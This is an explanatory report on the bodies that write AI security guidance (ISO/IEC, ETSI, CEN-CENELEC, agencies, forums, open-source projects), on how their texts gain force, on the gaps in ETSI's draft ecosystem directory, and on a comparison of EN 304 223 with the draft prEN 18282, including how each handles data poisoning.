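# The organisations that shape AI security: standards bodies, industry forums and open-source projects

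## Who writes AI security guidance, and how it comes to bind anyone

AI security means protecting AI models and the systems built on them from attack, theft and misuse. This includes protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), its training data, and the software and machines that run it. Standards committees, government agencies, industry groups and volunteers all publish advice on how to do this. Much of the advice covers the same problems, and hardly any of it is compulsory when first published.

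AI safety and AI security are different subjects, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish them by intent. Security deals with deliberate attacks, such as when someone hides an instruction in text that a model reads and the model writes malicious code for the attacker. Safety deals with unintended harm, such as when a chatbot gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data and a patient follows it. They compare this to sending messages, where a checksum catches errors caused by noise, but an attacker who alters the message can recompute the checksum, so detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. A security failure can also cause a safety failure, as when a hacker takes over a self-driving car and it crashes.

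Using AI for defence is different again. When a company runs a model over its network logs to spot intruders, it is using the model to protect the network, rather than protecting the model.

Some documents define the scope of AI security differently. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, separates the security of AI from the use of AI for defence or attack. It gives two readings of the security of AI: a narrow one, about attacks on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI components and data, and a broad one that adds features such as data quality and explainability. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also counts AI-powered defensive tools as part of AI security. Two documents with "AI security" in the title may therefore have little in common, so it is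 worth checking their scope before calling them rivals.

### The kinds of organisation

A formal standards body is one that states or treaties recognise as issuing standards by consensus and ballot. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both in Geneva, follow the same rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives. A new edition took effect on 5 October 2026. The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, so a company that wants to influence a standard normally goes through its own country's body. The members' dues pay for most of the Geneva offices' expenses, and the experts' time and travel are additional costs.

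A standard starts as a proposal. Two-thirds of the committee's participating members (the countries that have signed up to work on it) must vote for it, not counting abstentions, and four or five of them must name experts to do the work. Those experts draft the text in a working group. ISO says they act as independent experts, not as national delegates. The committee then has at least eight weeks to comment. Its chair decides whether there is consensus, which the rulebook defines as general agreement with no "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, and an objector has a right to be heard but cannot veto the text.

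All national bodies then vote on the draft over 12 weeks, and it must pass two tests. At least two-thirds of the participating members' votes must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against. The second test means that countries that took no part in the drafting can help defeat the draft. If 20 participating members vote, 16 for and 4 against, the draft passes the first test with 80 per cent. But if ten other countries also vote and five of them vote against, 9 of the 30 votes are negative, or 30 per cent, and the draft fails.

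A draft that passes but needs technical changes usually goes to a final six-week vote. For a text that goes through every stage, the standard ballots and comment period take 38 weeks in total, excluding writing time. ISO (2026) told its committees in May that a single deadline would replace several older timetables. Under the new rules, a project has 36 months to reach the final approval stage, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. If it misses that deadline, the central office cancels it automatically.

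ISO and IEC own the finished text of their standards, and readers generally have to buy it. This applies even to guidance on how to use other standards, such as ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Guidance on using ISO and IEC standards in a cybersecurity framework* (2026).

ISO and IEC can also publish some documents more quickly than International Standards. A committee can issue a Technical Specification on a subject still in development, or a Publicly Available Specification, which may be adopted from an outside organisation, to meet an urgent need. The rulebook permits competing specifications on one subject, provided none conflicts with an existing International Standard, although it also instructs ISO and IEC to avoid duplicating each other's work.

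Companies can join the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) directly. It has more than 900 member organisations, including universities and public authorities, and a quarter are small or medium-sized firms. Existing members must agree by consensus to admit newcomers, and ETSI polls them online four times a year, according to its *Questions about the application process and payment*. Every member pays a yearly contribution, which for governments depends on the country's GDP. According to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, a European Standard goes through the national standards organisations, while an "ETSI Standard" needs the approval of the whole membership. Finished texts are free to download. Working drafts normally require a login, according to UKTIN's British telecoms guide, *ETSI European Telecommunications Standards Institute*.

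The other kinds of organisation have no common rulebook, and practice varies from group to group. The usual arrangements look like this:

| | Who may join | Who pays | Who approves a text | How long it takes | Free to read? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Nobody joins; outsiders comment on drafts or sit on expert groups | Taxpayers | The agency itself | Months to a few years | Nearly always |
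| Industry forum | Organisations, mostly companies, that apply or receive an invitation | Members, through fees and staff time | A board or working group, under the forum's own charter | Months | Often, though some material is for members only |
| Volunteer community | Anyone | Donors, sponsors and the volunteers themselves | Project leaders, after open discussion | Weeks to months, with frequent revisions | Yes |
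| Open-source project | Anyone may propose a change | Contributors' employers, foundations, volunteers | The maintainers, who accept or reject each change | Hours to months per change | Yes, and free to reuse under the licence |

The ENISA report is fairly typical of agency work. Three authors wrote it, the European Commission commented on drafts, and an expert group checked the result. ENISA then published it without a vote by any country, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit.

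Industry forums range from loose coalitions, such as the Open Secure AI Alliance, to groups that write detailed technical requirements. Expert groups without formal standing also write such requirements. One example is the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which was shaped by people from AI companies, chip suppliers, data centres and government. It is named after the top level of a scale that the research institute RAND devised for protecting model weights. That level means defence against the best-funded state attackers. The task force is not a formal standards body, but any group can call its document a standard.

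### How a voluntary text gains force

AI security guidance becomes binding when someone with power over others decides to rely on it, which happens in several ways. Publication alone does not oblige anyone to follow it.

AI security guidance becomes binding most directly through law. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes "incorporation by reference", where a statute or regulation names a standard and so makes it part of the rule. The EU has a softer version that relies on harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements of an EU law such as the AI Act. It may still prove compliance some other way, but it must then make the case itself.

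Formal standards can also displace other standards. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) set 30 September 2026 as the date for withdrawing any conflicting national standard. This places no duty on companies and does not affect guidance from agencies, forums or volunteers.

Governments can also require the AI systems they buy to meet a particular guidance document, and suppliers who want the contract will then meet it. Private buyers can do the same. If a bank's contract requires its AI supplier to follow a named guide, ignoring the guide is a breach of contract, whether the guide is an ISO standard or a volunteer project's checklist.

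Certification works through outside auditors. Many companies hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, or commission a SOC 2 audit, an accountant's report on a service provider's controls. Companies get these because customers ask for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes both practices as mature and widely adopted, but adds that the security problems specific to the most advanced AI systems get comparatively little outside scrutiny. Such audits provide good evidence about a company's ordinary IT security but much weaker evidence about its models.

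The last route needs no official. A default setting in widely used code can bind more people than a standard that took three years to write. For example, if the most popular tool for downloading AI models began to reject files without a valid digital signature in a certain format, developers who want an audience would adopt that format within weeks, even if they never read the document that specifies it.

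The different ways guidance becomes binding favour different authors. Legislators tend to cite formal bodies because a vote by national members makes the choice easier to defend, while maintainers of popular code can impose their own choices on its users without anyone's approval. A document with official standing in one place can therefore be irrelevant in another.

### Overlap, insularity and fragmentation

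With so many bodies writing guidance, people often complain about duplication, and they tend to conflate overlap, insularity and fragmentation. Overlap means that two or more bodies work on the same subject or have the same members. Insularity means that bodies work on the same subject without taking part in, citing or aligning with one another's work. As a result, users may face fragmentation, which means several texts that differ in terms, scope or requirements, with no clear order among them.

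A standards committee and a volunteer project could both write about the theft of model weights and share half their members. If they agreed that the committee would write the requirements and the volunteers would write worked examples that refer to them, the groups would overlap heavily without being insular, and a company reading both texts would find one set of rules.

Now suppose the two groups have no members in common and never read each other's drafts, but happen to arrive at the same twelve measures in the same words. They are insular, and users suffer no fragmentation. (Some overlap remains even here, since two groups must share a subject before their silence counts as insularity. They share no members.)

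Finally, suppose the volunteers give up and only the committee is left. In spring it publishes a guide to "model theft", and in autumn a guide to "model extraction" that recommends different measures for the same attack. The committee doesn't say which guide takes precedence. Users now have fragmented guidance from a single author, without overlap or insularity.

Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for another. Faveri and colleagues cite a figure of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards from ISO, ETSI, the telecommunications arm of the UN's ITU and the engineers' association IEEE. That figure shows how much there is to read, but not whether the committees behind the texts talk to one another. Their observation that firms are unsure which texts to follow is closer to evidence of fragmentation.

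*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes a company whose departments each follow different guidance. The security team works towards ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. The engineers use the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards agency, and the lawyers read the EU's AI Act on their own. The company ends up with separate AI system inventories, risk registers and monitoring reports. Some of this is surely the company's own doing, since NIST has published tables that match its framework to international standards and the departments could have used them.

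Concern about fragmentation also affects how people design new texts. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls on NIST to cover protection against model tampering and model theft in one voluntary standard, so that companies do not face several competing ones. That would reduce fragmentation, at least among American texts. A 2024 draft survey by ETSI concluded that the bodies themselves are insular, but that is a separate claim and needs evidence about the bodies.

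### Four links that leave a trace

Connections between organisations are often informal, and outsiders can't see a phone call. Four kinds of link do show up in public documents.

Shared members are the easiest links between organisations to find, because the same company or person appears on two lists of contributors, but they are weak evidence by themselves. The SL5 Task Force warns that a name in its acknowledgements does not necessarily signal endorsement of everything in the standard, and someone who sits on two committees may carry ideas between them or may just attend.

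Formal liaison is an arrangement by which one body may see and comment on another's drafts. At ISO/IEC it comes in three categories:

- Category A organisations contribute to a whole committee, may nominate experts and may propose new standards.
- Category B is for intergovernmental organisations that want to stay informed.
- Category C organisations take part in a single working group.

Liaison organisations cannot vote, though their comments are treated the same as those from national bodies. Admission requires a two-thirds majority of the participating members who vote. Applicants must be non-profit, and for categories A and B they must also be legal entities with a membership, which excludes many loosely organised open-source projects. Category C is easier to enter. Liaison organisations must accept the ISO/IEC copyright policy, but contributors keep the right to publish their original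 text elsewhere, so a volunteer community can contribute material to a standard that is sold and still offer that material for free.

Citation is the third link, and whether it binds anyone depends on the type of reference. ETSI's baseline standard lists the OWASP AI Exchange (a volunteer guide), MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks and countermeasures), NIST's classification of attacks, and guidelines from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. These are all "informative" references, which show that the drafters knew the other work, but a company can conform to the standard without reading any of it. The standard lists no "normative" references, the ones a reader must apply.

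The fourth link is shared or mapped vocabulary. The same ETSI standard has five phases, from secure design to secure end of life, and a note maps them to the four corresponding life-cycle stages in ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terms. A crosswalk does this on a larger scale, using a table to match the items of one framework to those of another. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, can go further and adopt ISO and IEC texts outright under standing agreements, as Bezombes and colleagues describe.

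Mapping has limits because different wording sometimes reflects a difference of opinion. ETSI treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity, while Gekker and colleagues reject the idea that it is simply an extension of traditional cybersecurity. They recommend clearer shared terms, but they also want such disagreements written down and explained, since a common definition would only hide them.

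## ETSI's attempt to list every body in the field

ETSI was complaining about insular groups before it began working on AI. ETSI's *CYBER; Global Cyber Security Ecosystem* (2015) was the first edition of a directory of organisations working on ordinary cybersecurity. ETSI's cybersecurity committee compiled it mainly for its own use, because people who write standards need to know who else is writing them. In the last numbered edition, ETSI's *CYBER; Global Cyber Security Ecosystem* (2020), 23 of the 61 pages describe national arrangements country by country. ETSI complains in the introduction that the work is done by "frequently insular" groups in industry, academia and government, and that there are too many for any one person or group to discover and understand.

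ETSI also quotes an unnamed security leader who called the result "a fog of more". The people behind the CIS Controls, a ranked list of security measures, explained the phrase in a 2018 Global Security Mag news item, *ETSI publishes Critical Security Controls for Effective Cyber Defence as Technical Reports*. They said companies face so many competing tools, standards and recommendations that they can end up paralysed or distracted. Their remedy was a short list of things to do first. Readers can find the groups in ETSI's directory, but can't learn from it which to read first.

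In 2020 ETSI stopped issuing numbered editions and moved the text to a wiki, *CYBER Global Cyber Security Ecosystem*, which it meant to update continuously. The wiki has the same introduction, including both complaints.

### A public draft that ETSI has not approved

ETSI's committee on securing AI, TC SAI, first met in December 2023 and took over most of its early programme from a predecessor group. One of the new projects was a list of AI security bodies, according to slides by the committee's chair, Scott Cadzow (2024). Tony Rutkowski led the drafting as rapporteur. The resulting document, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI_TC); Global Ecosystem* (2024), or draft TR 104 029, went through six versions between January and December 2024.

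It's unclear whether ETSI has published the report. The December 2024 version is a "stable draft", which is stage 4 in ETSI's numbering of a document's life. Publication is stage 12, after the committee has endorsed a final text. But Cadzow (2025), in *A view from ETSI TC SAI*, listed the report under both recent publications and active work, and wrote that the committee "publishes" it at each meeting (the quotation marks are Cadzow's). In a report on the EU's AI Act, ETSI (2025) similarly described a rolling text that the committee makes public after every meeting.

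Anyone can read the list, but ETSI seems never to have formally approved it. iTeh's *Securing Artificial Intelligence TC*, a reseller's catalogue of the committee's 17 published documents, omits it but includes the companion report on security controls that Rutkowski also worked on. The committee's own web page in 2026, ETSI's *TC SAI*, does not mention it. There is no sign that ETSI has replaced or withdrawn the list. The December 2024 version appears to be the latest in circulation, but there may have been a later update, because Cadzow's slides include Meta and X among the companies covered and neither has an entry in that version.

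ETSI's cybersecurity committee took a similar document, *Cyber Security (CYBER); Risk Management Ecosystem* (2025), through approval to a numbered edition. The AI list is a working draft, so ETSI's members have not adopted its remark that "Insularity among these bodies is common" as their position.

### What the list contains

The draft has the same six categories as the older directory. Groups listed under a parent organisation, such as the attack catalogue ATLAS under MITRE, are not counted separately here.

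| Category | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Forums that develop techniques, standards and practices | 48 | OWASP AI Exchange, NIST, NATO, World Bank |
| Major developer forums | 25 | GitHub Universe, OpenAI's developer conference, Cisco, Tesla |
| Continuous information exchange | 1 | The .ai internet domain |
| Centres of excellence | 16 | Stanford Center for AI Safety, Germany's DFKI, Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute |
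| Libraries, conferences and publications | 9 | World Summit AI, Dreamforce, Ray Summit |
| Heritage sites and historical collections | 2 | Museum of AI, a 2017 Harvard article on the history of AI |

That makes 101 entries of very different kinds. The OWASP AI Exchange and the AI security group at the Open Source Security Foundation exist to work on AI security. The entries for two UN trade bodies, UNCITRAL and UNCTAD, don't mention AI at all. MIT's AI Risk Repository is a database, and the "AI Safety Summit Coalition" is a set of countries that signed a declaration. ETSI defined a forum in its older directory as a continuing body set up to reach agreement on techniques, standards or practices. The AI draft has no such definition, and several of its 48 forums would not meet the older one.

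Only about a quarter of the 48 entries describe work on protecting AI systems. Many of the rest concern the use of AI. The mobile-standards partnership 3GPP is listed because it is bringing AI into phone networks, and the US defence research agency DARPA partly because it runs a contest in which AI helps to protect software. The total therefore greatly overstates how many bodies write guidance on securing AI models.

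Still, ETSI had good reason to be inclusive. It wanted to catch groups that people often overlook, and for a committee deciding whom to contact, an unnecessary entry takes a minute to read, while a missing one could mean months of duplicated work. (Rutkowski has argued against trying to avoid duplication, so the list is hardly a call for fewer bodies.) But an inclusive list on this subject has no natural end. In his February 2024 slides, *AI Ecosystem and Critical Security Controls*, Rutkowski wrote that almost every company, institution and standards body was doing AI work. If he is right, the test for inclusion excludes almost nobody, and the 101 entries are a sample whose selection nobody has explained.

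The same slides give early counts of more than 40 forums and more than 22 developer forums. By December the counts were 48 and 25. Some of the increase came from new bodies, such as the AI centre that the UN's industrial development agency opened in Shanghai in July 2024. But the entries have no founding dates and no record of when Rutkowski added them, so it's unclear how much of the increase was due to growth in the field and how much to a more thorough search.

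### Nine definitions and forty groups

The draft also lists nine definitions of artificial intelligence without indicating which one applies. They differ even on what kind of thing AI is. Google Cloud defines it as a set of technologies, Amazon Web Services as a field of computer science, Microsoft Azure as a capability of a computer system, and the OECD as a machine-based system.

Organisations define AI differently, and this fragmentation can change what a security rule covers. A bank might screen payments with a filter made entirely of rules that its staff wrote by hand. Guidelines led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre define AI as machine learning, in which nobody has to program the rules explicitly, so they don't cover the filter. ISO/IEC defines AI as an engineered system that generates outputs such as recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which arguably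 includes the filter. A bank that followed both texts would have to decide for itself whether the filter needed AI-specific protection.

Among the nine, however, ISO/IEC and the ITU's standards arm use the same definition, and the EU's is very close to the OECD's. Such similar wording would be unlikely if the bodies had ignored each other completely, so the definitions are also evidence of contact between them.

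ETSI's entry for itself shows how much a count depends on the counting rule. According to the draft, ETSI has 39 groups besides TC SAI and an internal coordination group, with a total of 176 AI work items (documents that a committee has agreed to write). But the draft then lists 40 abbreviations for these groups. Four are subgroups of one project on network virtualisation, and another is TC SAI's predecessor.

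Other counts of ETSI's AI bodies are much lower. ETSI cites its own 2023 paper, which found 16 technical bodies active in AI, and the European Commission says ETSI coordinates "a dozen". Markus Mueck, ETSI's board chair, writes in *ETSI Activities in Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) that two committees do most of the work on AI and data.

These counts are compatible because they use different criteria. A group with a single AI document on its programme belongs in the longest count but not in Mueck's. Yet even for ETSI's own committees, which it knows better than those of other organisations, the count can range from two to forty. A worldwide total is therefore of little use without a definition of what qualifies.

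### Gaps and mistakes

The draft aims to list everyone, but its omissions are quite serious. Under ISO, it mentions several committees with significant cybersecurity work but names only SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on artificial intelligence. It leaves out SC 27, the joint committee on information security, which wrote ISO/IEC 27090, the standard on security threats to AI systems. ETSI must have known about SC 27, because the older directory takes its definitions of cybersecurity and cyberspace from that committee's glossary. A reader who used the AI draft to find the people writing ISO's AI security guidance would go to the wrong committee.

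Three prominent industry groups are missing as well:

- The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers founded in July 2023
- MLCommons, a consortium best known for its AI benchmarks
- The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which launched in July 2024

The first two existed before Rutkowski's first version. CoSAI came too late for the early versions but could have been included in those of September and December. It is a project of OASIS, a standards consortium that does have an entry. The only standard that entry lists is a 2001 markup language for AI. Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing AI models, has no entry among the developer forums, although BlackBerry and Tesla do.

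The draft misstates the role of at least one body. It says that the US cybersecurity agency CISA runs the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue of software flaws. NIST ran that database in 2024, so anyone relying on the draft to request better coverage of flaws in AI models would have written to the wrong agency. The error may have arisen because CISA sponsors the related CVE programme, which gives each known flaw an identification number.

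Smaller errors suggest that nobody checked the text closely before release. One sentence mentions two EU "legislative enactments" but lists three. The third, the AI Liability Directive, was only a proposal, as the draft's reference list shows.

### Why it dates so fast

Parts of the list were out of date before the final version appeared. The Global Partnership on AI has its own entry, although it had merged with the OECD in mid-2024, according to the cover of GPAI's *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (2025). The entry for Google still lists the Bard chatbot, which Google had renamed Gemini ten months before the final version. The only entry for information exchange gives a count of .ai domains from November 2023.

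Other parts were soon out of date. The annex on national arrangements covers only Britain and the United States, and one of its two American documents is President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Cadzow reported that, by May 2025, ETSI had merged three of the forty groups listed under its own entry into a new committee on data.

New subjects can also appear between versions. In a 2025 letter, the ITU's security study group told the IETF, which develops internet standards, that agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as answer questions) was a new topic that had "emerged and grew since December 2024" (ITU-T, 2025). The last version of ETSI's draft dates from that same month and contains nothing on the security of agents.

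The value of a directory depends on every entry being current, whereas a technical standard can stay useful for years because its readers want a fixed text. Directory entries go out of date whenever an organisation merges, renames a product or sets up a working group. A wiki or a rolling draft makes corrections easier to publish, but someone still has to notice the changes and update the text.

### What the list shows about insularity

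ETSI set out to record the bodies "including relationships among them" and reserved an annex for diagrams of these, but the annex is blank. The remark about insularity therefore has no evidence to support it. The remark also closely resembles the phrase in the older directory, which was about cybersecurity in general, so ETSI may well have carried the judgement over to AI without testing it again.

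Some of the draft's own entries suggest otherwise. One describes how the British government brought a code of practice to TC SAI, where it became the basis of ETSI's security standard. Another describes a European committee whose job is to turn standards, mainly from ISO, into European ones. A third describes how closely the mobile operators' association GSMA works with 3GPP's security group. Cadzow, who chairs TC SAI, also links ETSI to the EU agency ENISA, having co-written its report on AI standards with two others.

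The draft leaves out other links that Rutkowski knew of. In his February slides, Rutkowski mentioned that ETSI was collaborating with the Cloud Security Alliance on security controls for AI, but the alliance's entry in the draft omits this. In May 2024, the month of the fourth version, TC SAI sent the ITU's security group a formal update, *LS/i on Information and status update to ITU-T SG17* (2024). At the end of that year, ETSI had more than 100 partnership agreements across all its work.

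The remark may still be true, because an agreement can go unused for years and most of those 100 probably have little to do with AI security. But ETSI had material for the diagrams and did not draw them, so the blank annex does not show that the bodies have no dealings with one another.

Even if the list were accurate and complete, readers couldn't tell from it whose guidance is good or whether anyone follows it, because it describes each body briefly and usually in terms close to the body's own publicity. The length of an entry doesn't indicate the body's influence either. The OWASP AI Exchange gets two sentences, while RAND's entry goes back to an AI program from 1957.

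Bezombes and colleagues' report for ENISA is narrower. It has about four pages on the main standards bodies, followed by about eight on what existing standards do and don't cover. It is much less useful for finding an obscure working group, but readers can learn from it where guidance is missing, which they couldn't learn from a directory.

Correspondence is a better source on who works with whom. The ITU keeps a public register of formal letters between its groups and other bodies. On 11 December 2025 its security group wrote to TC SAI, SC 27, SC 42, the OECD and others about its strategy for AI security. A second letter of the same date, about testing AI agents, went to ETSI's old AI security group, which TC SAI had replaced two years earlier. TC SAI still answered both in March 2026. The register shows regular contact, but not whether either side changed a draft as a result.

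## Two European standards for the cybersecurity of AI

Europe's recognised standards bodies have produced two texts on protecting AI systems from attack. ETSI published EN 304 223, its baseline security standard, in December 2025. CEN and CENELEC, which work on AI through a joint committee, JTC 21, have a draft, prEN 18282. The texts cover many of the same attacks, but only the CEN-CENELEC one is meant to give companies a presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act.

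### From a British code to a European Standard

ETSI began working on AI security in 2019 with an industry specification group, which studies a subject before anyone writes formal standards on it. Digital Watch's *ETSI establishes specification group on securing AI* lists three tasks for the group: protecting AI from attack, countering attacks that use AI, and using AI for defence. By March 2023 the group had published five reports and had seven more in progress, according to Bezombes and colleagues. The reports were groundwork for binding requirements "if such are proven to be required". A full committee, TC SAI, took over in December 2023 and has since replaced at least seven of the group's reports with its own versions.

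The text of EN 304 223, by contrast, derives from guidelines that the British and American cybersecurity agencies wrote together in 2023, according to Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a blog post from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Agencies in many other countries endorsed the guidelines, which follow an AI system through design, development, deployment and operation. The department based a voluntary code of practice on them, adding a stage for the end of a system's life, and published it in January 2025. TC SAI turned the code into a Technical Specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025.

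The British origin is still visible in the European Standard. In a table of definitions, ETSI explains that it has a category for end-users because "the voluntary Code" placed expectations on developers and others, but it doesn't identify the code.

The text also had to go through the national standards organisations to become a European Standard. ETSI submitted it to them on 8 September 2025 and adopted it on 8 December. In Britain, the AI Standards Hub held an online session for industry in November, and Hall writes that the department and the British Standards Institution (BSI) were also gathering views. The step from specification to standard took eight months, which is fast, but much of the drafting had already happened in London.

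The standard has the same 13 principles as the April specification, in the same five phases, and the same number of provisions, 72. In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Forty-nine of the provisions contain at least one "shall", and the other 23 contain only recommendations. For example, developers have to publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities, but ETSI only recommends that they hire independent security testers.

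### A draft built around one paragraph of law

CEN and CENELEC started from the AI Act. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. High-risk systems include those that employers use to select job applicants and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. The fifth paragraph of the article deals with cybersecurity and names five problems:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data
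- model poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates pre-trained components
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

The law calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the enquiry draft of prEN 18282, repeats this list almost word for word in its scope. Its central chapter covers the five problems in order, with the same five steps for each. The committee also added a clause on threats to generative AI, which the law's paragraph does not mention.

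The European Commission requested standards for high-risk AI from CEN and CENELEC, but not from ETSI, in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and the next one, in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. Work on the cybersecurity standard began on 2 October 2024, 17 months after the request, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the page on the project by DIN, the German standards body. JTC 21's working group 5 is writing the text, with a Danish secretariat.

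In late 2025 JTC 21 adopted a new calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports that the Commission also confirmed it would have every requested standard assessed for eligibility as a harmonised standard before the public enquiry. This early check takes time, but it makes the Commission less likely to reject a text after countries have commented on it.

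The enquiry on prEN 18282 opened on 7 May 2026. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, gives 27 August 2025 as the due date for that step, so it opened more than eight months late. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German edition of the draft, was open for public comment from 15 May to 15 July.

Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026, 18 days after the German enquiry closed, so companies would have had to comply without a finished standard. In July, partly because the standards were missing, the EU postponed the rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

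By October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published only one of the requested standards, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research. The cybersecurity text was still a draft. iTeh Standards lists 12 January 2027 as its planned publication date, which would give companies almost eleven months before the first high-risk rules apply. But the committee must first resolve the comments and get the final text approved, and after two missed deadlines I would not plan around January. The Commission must then cite the standard in the Official Journal.

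### Scope, duties and legal effect

| | EN 304 223 (ETSI) | prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | European Standard since December 2025 | Draft that has been through public enquiry |
| Systems covered | AI models and systems at any level of risk, except research systems that nobody will deploy | High-risk AI systems; others may use it too |
| Main addressees | Developers, system operators and data custodians | Providers, the companies that put a system on the market or into service |
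| Ordinary IT security | Partly included | Left to other standards |
| Room for discretion | Operators may weigh costs and their own risk tolerance | Providers may use alternative measures if they justify them |
| Effect under the AI Act | No presumption of conformity | Presumption for the cybersecurity requirements it covers, once cited in the Official Journal |

The two standards address different parties, which matters most to organisations that buy AI. A hospital that installs a diagnostic tool is a system operator in ETSI's terms, so it has duties of its own, such as testing the tool before use and keeping logs. The CEN-CENELEC draft is aimed mainly at the company that sells the tool. The two sets of roles do not match exactly. ETSI notes that a developer can be a "provider" under the AI Act, and that an operator can become one by changing the system.

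ETSI's standard is also broader. It covers staff training, access control, security updates and the disposal of old models. CEN-CENELEC's draft excludes conventional cybersecurity and puts organisational controls, such as an information security management system, in an annex of recommendations. It has more detail on attacks specific to AI, with a full chapter on testing.

Neither text is clearly stricter. ETSI requires developers and operators to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks, but it sets no pass mark. A companion specification, TS 104 216, gives guidance on checking conformity. CEN-CENELEC promises "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate, and its testing chapter ends with a clause on acceptance criteria. But it accepts that some techniques are not mature enough for every system. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use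 something else and explain why in its technical documentation.

### A company that follows only the ETSI standard

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, which the AI Act treats as high-risk. It follows all 72 of ETSI's provisions, including the recommendations, and pays an independent tester to check the result. A customer asks whether the product therefore meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

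The company can show that it meets a European baseline. Its threat model, inventory of data and models, records of where its training data came from, test results, and plans for incidents and recovery are all useful evidence for Article 15.

A company that follows EN 304 223 does not gain a presumption of conformity, because the standard is not harmonised under the AI Act. The company therefore has to make its own case that its measures are appropriate to the system and its risks. It could begin with TR 104 065, ETSI's May 2025 comparison of its own work with the AI Act. The report links seven of the 13 principles to Article 15 and others to the articles on risk management, data and human oversight.

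That comparison is fairly weak evidence. ETSI matches whole principles to whole articles, without examining whether following a provision would satisfy a particular legal requirement. It warns that conforming to a listed document does not completely ensure conformity with the intent of the corresponding article. In a separate table that goes through the AI Act article by article, the entry for Article 15 doesn't mention the baseline requirements. It cites a specification on transparency instead, and describes metrics for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as a topic "gaining interest".

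The company would also have to reconsider how it judged its risks. Under EN 304 223, operators choose their controls partly by cost and "corporate risk tolerance", and controls chosen this way may not satisfy the AI Act. An employer might tolerate an attack that pushes a few good applicants down the list, because it can still fill the job. But those applicants lose a fair chance of being hired, and the Act exists partly to protect their fundamental rights.

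Bezombes and colleagues identified a related problem in 2023, when they studied which existing standards could support the future AI Act. They argued that general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 could help a great deal, because AI is essentially software. But those standards apply to organisations, while the right security measures depend on the particular system. EN 304 223 focuses more on the system than ISO/IEC 27001 does, though many of its provisions still concern how an organisation operates.

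The lack of a harmonised standard has a more concrete effect on some products. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a company selling high-risk biometric systems could assess its own product only if it had fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needed an outside assessor. A company selling recruitment software could assess its own product whether or not it had applied them.

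Switching to prEN 18282 today would not solve the company's problem, because a draft gives no presumption of conformity either. Even the finished standard would cover only cybersecurity. CEN-CENELEC intends it for use alongside other standards, and Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists separate drafts on risk management, logging, transparency and human oversight.

### Poisoned training data in both texts

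Poisoning is a useful test case because both committees deal with it explicitly. An attacker might publish web pages designed to make a model favour a certain answer, then wait for a developer to collect them as training data.

ETSI's provisions on this are free to read but spread across the standard. The free preview of prEN 18282 shows the structure and definitions, but the detailed measures are in the paid text. Bezombes and colleagues complained in 2023 that it was almost impossible to see what many AI standards contained during their development. The table below sorts ETSI's main provisions under the CEN-CENELEC draft's headings.

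| Heading in prEN 18282 | Closest provisions in EN 304 223 | Force in EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Check and clean data and inputs, and repeat this when revising the model after user feedback; protect programming interfaces from attack | Required |
| Detect | Analyse logs for anomalies that poisoning could cause | Recommended |
| Respond | Create, test and maintain an incident plan | Required |
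| Resolve | Be able to restore a known good state | Recommended |
| Control | Give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems | Required |
| Poisoning resistance testing | Test security before release, with no specific test for poisoning | Required |

The matches are approximate, especially for "control", which CEN-CENELEC defines as limiting or managing the consequences of an attack over time. ETSI did not write its provisions to fit these headings.

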